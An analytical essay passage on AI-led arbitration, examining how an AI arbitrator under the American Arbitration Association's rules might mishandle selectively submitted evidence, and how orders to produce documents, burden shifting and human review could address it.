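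The human arbitrator may also have trouble noticing that evidence is missing. According to the law firm Dechert, the arbitrator evaluates the AI system's summary and the parties' comments, then directs the system to produce a legal analysis and a draft. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) says the arbitrator is responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies. *The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment* (2026), an article on the association's website, mentions the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the drafts but takes the more hopeful view that they will be extra vigilant. Even a vigilant arbitrator can only compare the draft with the file, which will show whether the system misread a report but may not show that a report was never submitted.

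If the system counted silence against the contractor, the contractor would have no chance to explain that silence. The parties never see the draft, and after signing the ruling, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

The order of submissions matters too. A customer who brings the claim can answer the contractor's three passes in the reply, with copies of any failed reports they have. If the contractor brings the claim, for unpaid fees, it can save some of its evidence for the reply. The customer then has no right to submit more evidence unless they paid $2,500 to make a counterclaim, and that evidence can only address the counterclaim. The first version of the rules, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), did not provide for that further reply.

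### Who should agree to this procedure?

A contractor that is hiding failed inspections has a good reason to agree to AI arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's AI rules have no provision on the production of information or on the arbitrator's enforcement powers, while one set of its rules for human arbitrators has a provision on each. If the contractor refuses AI arbitration and the contract already requires arbitration with the association, the case goes to a human arbitrator under the ordinary rules.

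A customer who knows that the contractor holds the reports should therefore probably choose the human arbitrator, if the claim is large enough to justify the cost. But a customer who has never heard of the other seven inspections won't know that this choice matters. The association could catch some of these cases, since it may remove any case it thinks does not fit the platform.

The customer can also create some evidence about the missing reports. Before filing, they can email the contractor to ask for all ten reports, then upload the email and any reply. If the contractor refuses, the refusal becomes part of the customer's submission, so the AI system and the human arbitrator may both consider it.

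### A private system that orders evidence

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren's *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (2025) describes Arbitrus.ai, an automated arbitrator that two of the three built for their company, Fortuna Arbitration. After the written arguments, the system orders both sides to submit evidence. Each side then has seven days to object or to request more. If the system grants a request, the other side has seven days to supply the evidence. The company reserves the right to have people review the system's work before the parties see it.

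This procedure would let the customer ask for the seven reports. However, during the written arguments, before anyone has to submit evidence, either side may ask for a ruling that ends the case. The contractor could then argue that the customer has no proof of a defect, even though the proof is in the reports the customer was about to request. Discovery protects the customer only if the system does not decide disputed facts before that stage.

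Gandall and colleagues tested the system on 100 AI-written disputes modelled on real cases. They found no invented material, no incomplete rulings and two sources that did not support the point they were cited for. They counted a ruling as complete if it addressed every issue, whether or not the system had all the evidence. Both sides had finished their arguments in these disputes, so the test doesn't show whether the system can recognise a reasonable request for documents, or what it does when a party ignores an order. The system used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now far behind the best ones. Newer models may well write better rulings, but no published test seems to show how an AI arbitrator handles a contested request for evidence.

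### What needs a court

Many international arbitrators follow the International Bar Association's rules on taking evidence, last revised in 2020. A party may request a document or a narrow category of documents, but must explain why they matter and why it believes the other side has them. The other side may object, for instance because the documents are privileged or would be unreasonably burdensome to find. If a party does not produce a document that the arbitrators ordered, or one that was requested and that it did not object to producing, and gives no satisfactory explanation, the arbitrators may infer that the document would hurt that party. The arbitrators may also request documents themselves, question witnesses, and appoint an expert whose report the parties can answer.

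An AI arbitrator could use some of these tools alone, provided that the parties' agreement authorised it.

| Tool | What an AI arbitrator could do alone | What it would need help with |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a party | Ask them, and weigh the answer or the silence | Nothing |
| Order to a party to produce documents | Issue the order, and draw an inference if the party refuses | A court, to force the party to hand them over |
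| Documents from an outsider, such as the inspector | Ask for voluntary copies | A court, to compel an unwilling outsider |
| Expert examination of the building | Draft the questions and read the report | A person to do the work, money to pay for it and access to the site |

Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, arbitrators can summon people to appear and bring documents, but only a court can enforce the summons. A court might refuse to enforce one that no human arbitrator had signed.

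An order can be useful even if nobody can enforce it, because it changes what the contractor's silence means. The three selected passes alone leave the probability of a defect at 45%. Suppose the AI arbitrator orders the contractor to produce the other seven results. Contractors with six passes or fewer refuse, because they would lose on the full record. Those with seven or more would win, so they comply, except for 5% who refuse for some unrelated reason. The probability of seeing both the original three passes and a refusal is 0.781 if the work is defective and 0.165 if it is sound. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.7 and raises the probability of a defect to 83%.

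With this order, the arbitrator rules for the wrong side in about 11% of cases. It would be wrong in 42% if it accepted any three passes, and in 9% if it always had the full record. So an order the contractor is free to ignore gives nearly all the benefit of one it must obey. The inference is also fairly robust, because a refusal makes a defect more likely than not unless at least about 80% of contractors with good records would refuse too.

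The calculation assumes that the arbitrator knows there were ten inspections. A vague order to produce "all relevant documents" is much weaker, because a contractor can claim to have obeyed it after submitting three.

### Secrecy, cost and control

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how parties resist requests for evidence in lawsuits about AI and other automated systems. Judges, not AI systems, decided these cases, but the disputes show what happens when one side controls the proof. Cen and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in which the developer argues that the other side has not shown why it needs access, but the other side can't show this without access.

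Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court reasoned that the defence could understand the method from patents, published articles and other descriptions. A New Jersey court ordered access in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting the program.

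The defence in *Pickett* could support its request by pointing to FST, a similar program whose code had become available through a court order in an earlier case. An audit of that code had found that FST excluded some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which the documentation did not reveal. This exclusion later proved to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Few parties have comparable evidence from a competitor's code.

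An AI arbitrator could easily create the same problem in the inspection case. If it ordered production only after the customer had shown that a defect was more likely than not, a customer who had shown a 45% probability would not get the seven reports, even though seeing them would lead the arbitrator to reverse a ruling for the contractor about half the time. The customer should only have to show that the reports probably exist and could change the result.

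Whether an order to produce helps depends on the barrier. Secrecy is often the easiest to deal with, because the arbitrator can limit who sees the material. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Suppose the contractor relies on a secret program that detects damp from photographs. The customer's expert could run the program on photographs of walls whose condition is known, instead of reading its code. If the program is wrong about 5% of walls, 60 randomly chosen tests have a 95% chance of exposing at least one error. If it is wrong about one wall in a thousand, the chance is only 6%. So testing can replace reading the code only when the alleged fault is common.

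Cost is a harder problem, because an order to produce documents can bring in 50,000 pages that the customer can't afford to study. An AI arbitrator can read them more cheaply than a human one, but the customer also needs to understand them well enough to answer the contractor. Shifting the burden of production to the contractor helps more here, because the contractor then has to find the inspection reports and explain them.

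A developer who controls a program may update or retire the version that caused the dispute, and no later order can bring that version back if nobody kept a copy. An early order to preserve it would help. Shifting the burden is reasonable if the contractor could have kept the old version, but not if an outside supplier controlled it. Cen and colleagues note that outsiders have stronger protection against compelled access, a common problem when an organisation buys its AI system instead of building it.

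Shifting the burden of persuasion helps only if the standard of proof is high, because three selected passes already make sound work 55% likely. If the contractor has to prove sound work to 75% and has seven passes, it will produce all seven, which raises the probability to at least 83%. This gets the evidence without an order, but a contractor that did good work and whose reports burned will lose the case.

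Disclosure orders seem to matter in practice. Cen and colleagues report that when courts have compelled disclosure, clear flaws in the AI systems have often led to settlements. They propose a three-part test for disclosure requests that draws on proportionality and reasonable alternatives. An AI arbitrator could apply such a test, but it would have to judge whether a claim of secrecy or expense was genuine, and the party making the claim usually knows the most about both.

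### Can an investigator stay neutral?

Critics of investigating adjudicators mainly worry that an adjudicator who looks for evidence will start to favour the theory that prompted the search, and that it will rely on material the parties had no chance to answer. An AI arbitrator with internet access might find complaints about the contractor on a review site and give them weight without telling the parties, even if the complaints concern a different company with a similar name.

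The association's rule against considering anything outside the submissions protects well against that, but it isn't a reason to prohibit orders to produce documents. If the contractor has to upload the seven reports, both sides can read them and comment before the ruling. An AI arbitrator could therefore be allowed to order a party to produce evidence without being allowed to search for evidence itself.

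Favouritism is a more serious concern, because the arbitrator's questions will often help the side with less evidence. But declining to ask is not neutral either, because it helps the side that selected the evidence. The wording of the request matters more. Suppose seven of the ten inspections passed, and an AI arbitrator that suspects the contractor asks only for failed reports. It will see three passes and three failures, the same record that misled the naive adjudicator when each side was limited to three reports. It should ask for all ten reports, give both sides its reasons, and let either side object. Its operator could also have one run of the model draft the requests and another decide the case.

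Human arbitrators sometimes investigate under similar safeguards. The American Arbitration Association's *2025 Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025) include a rule on inspections and investigations, and the International Bar Association's rules let the parties respond to an expert whom the arbitrators appoint. None of these procedures fully solves the problem of secret material. If only the AI arbitrator may read the contractor's source code, the customer can't respond to it. The customer needs at least an independent expert who may read the code under a duty of confidentiality.

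### Who has to weigh the evidence

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's ruling in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had relied on AI to write it and the AI had invented legal authorities. This was apparently the first time a state court had annulled an AI-drafted ruling (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*). The court held that decision-makers cannot delegate their authority (Gowling WLG, *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) summarises the position as allowing AI to assist with a decision but not to drive it.

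The errors concerned law, not facts, so the case bears only indirectly on missing evidence. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the annulment depended on whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure that the parties chose, not on the use of AI itself. Parties who use the association's service have agreed to let an AI system make a preliminary decision, so the same argument would not automatically succeed against them. But the association also promised them a human review, and an arbitrator who signed the draft without weighing the evidence would break that promise. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act (2024) similarly accepts AI as support for judges but requires humans to make the final decision.

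If the human arbitrator must weigh the evidence, they also need a way to find out whether there is more. An arbitrator might notice that the contractor's three reports are numbered 2, 5 and 9, but the association's current rules give the arbitrator five business days to decide the case and no express power to request the others.
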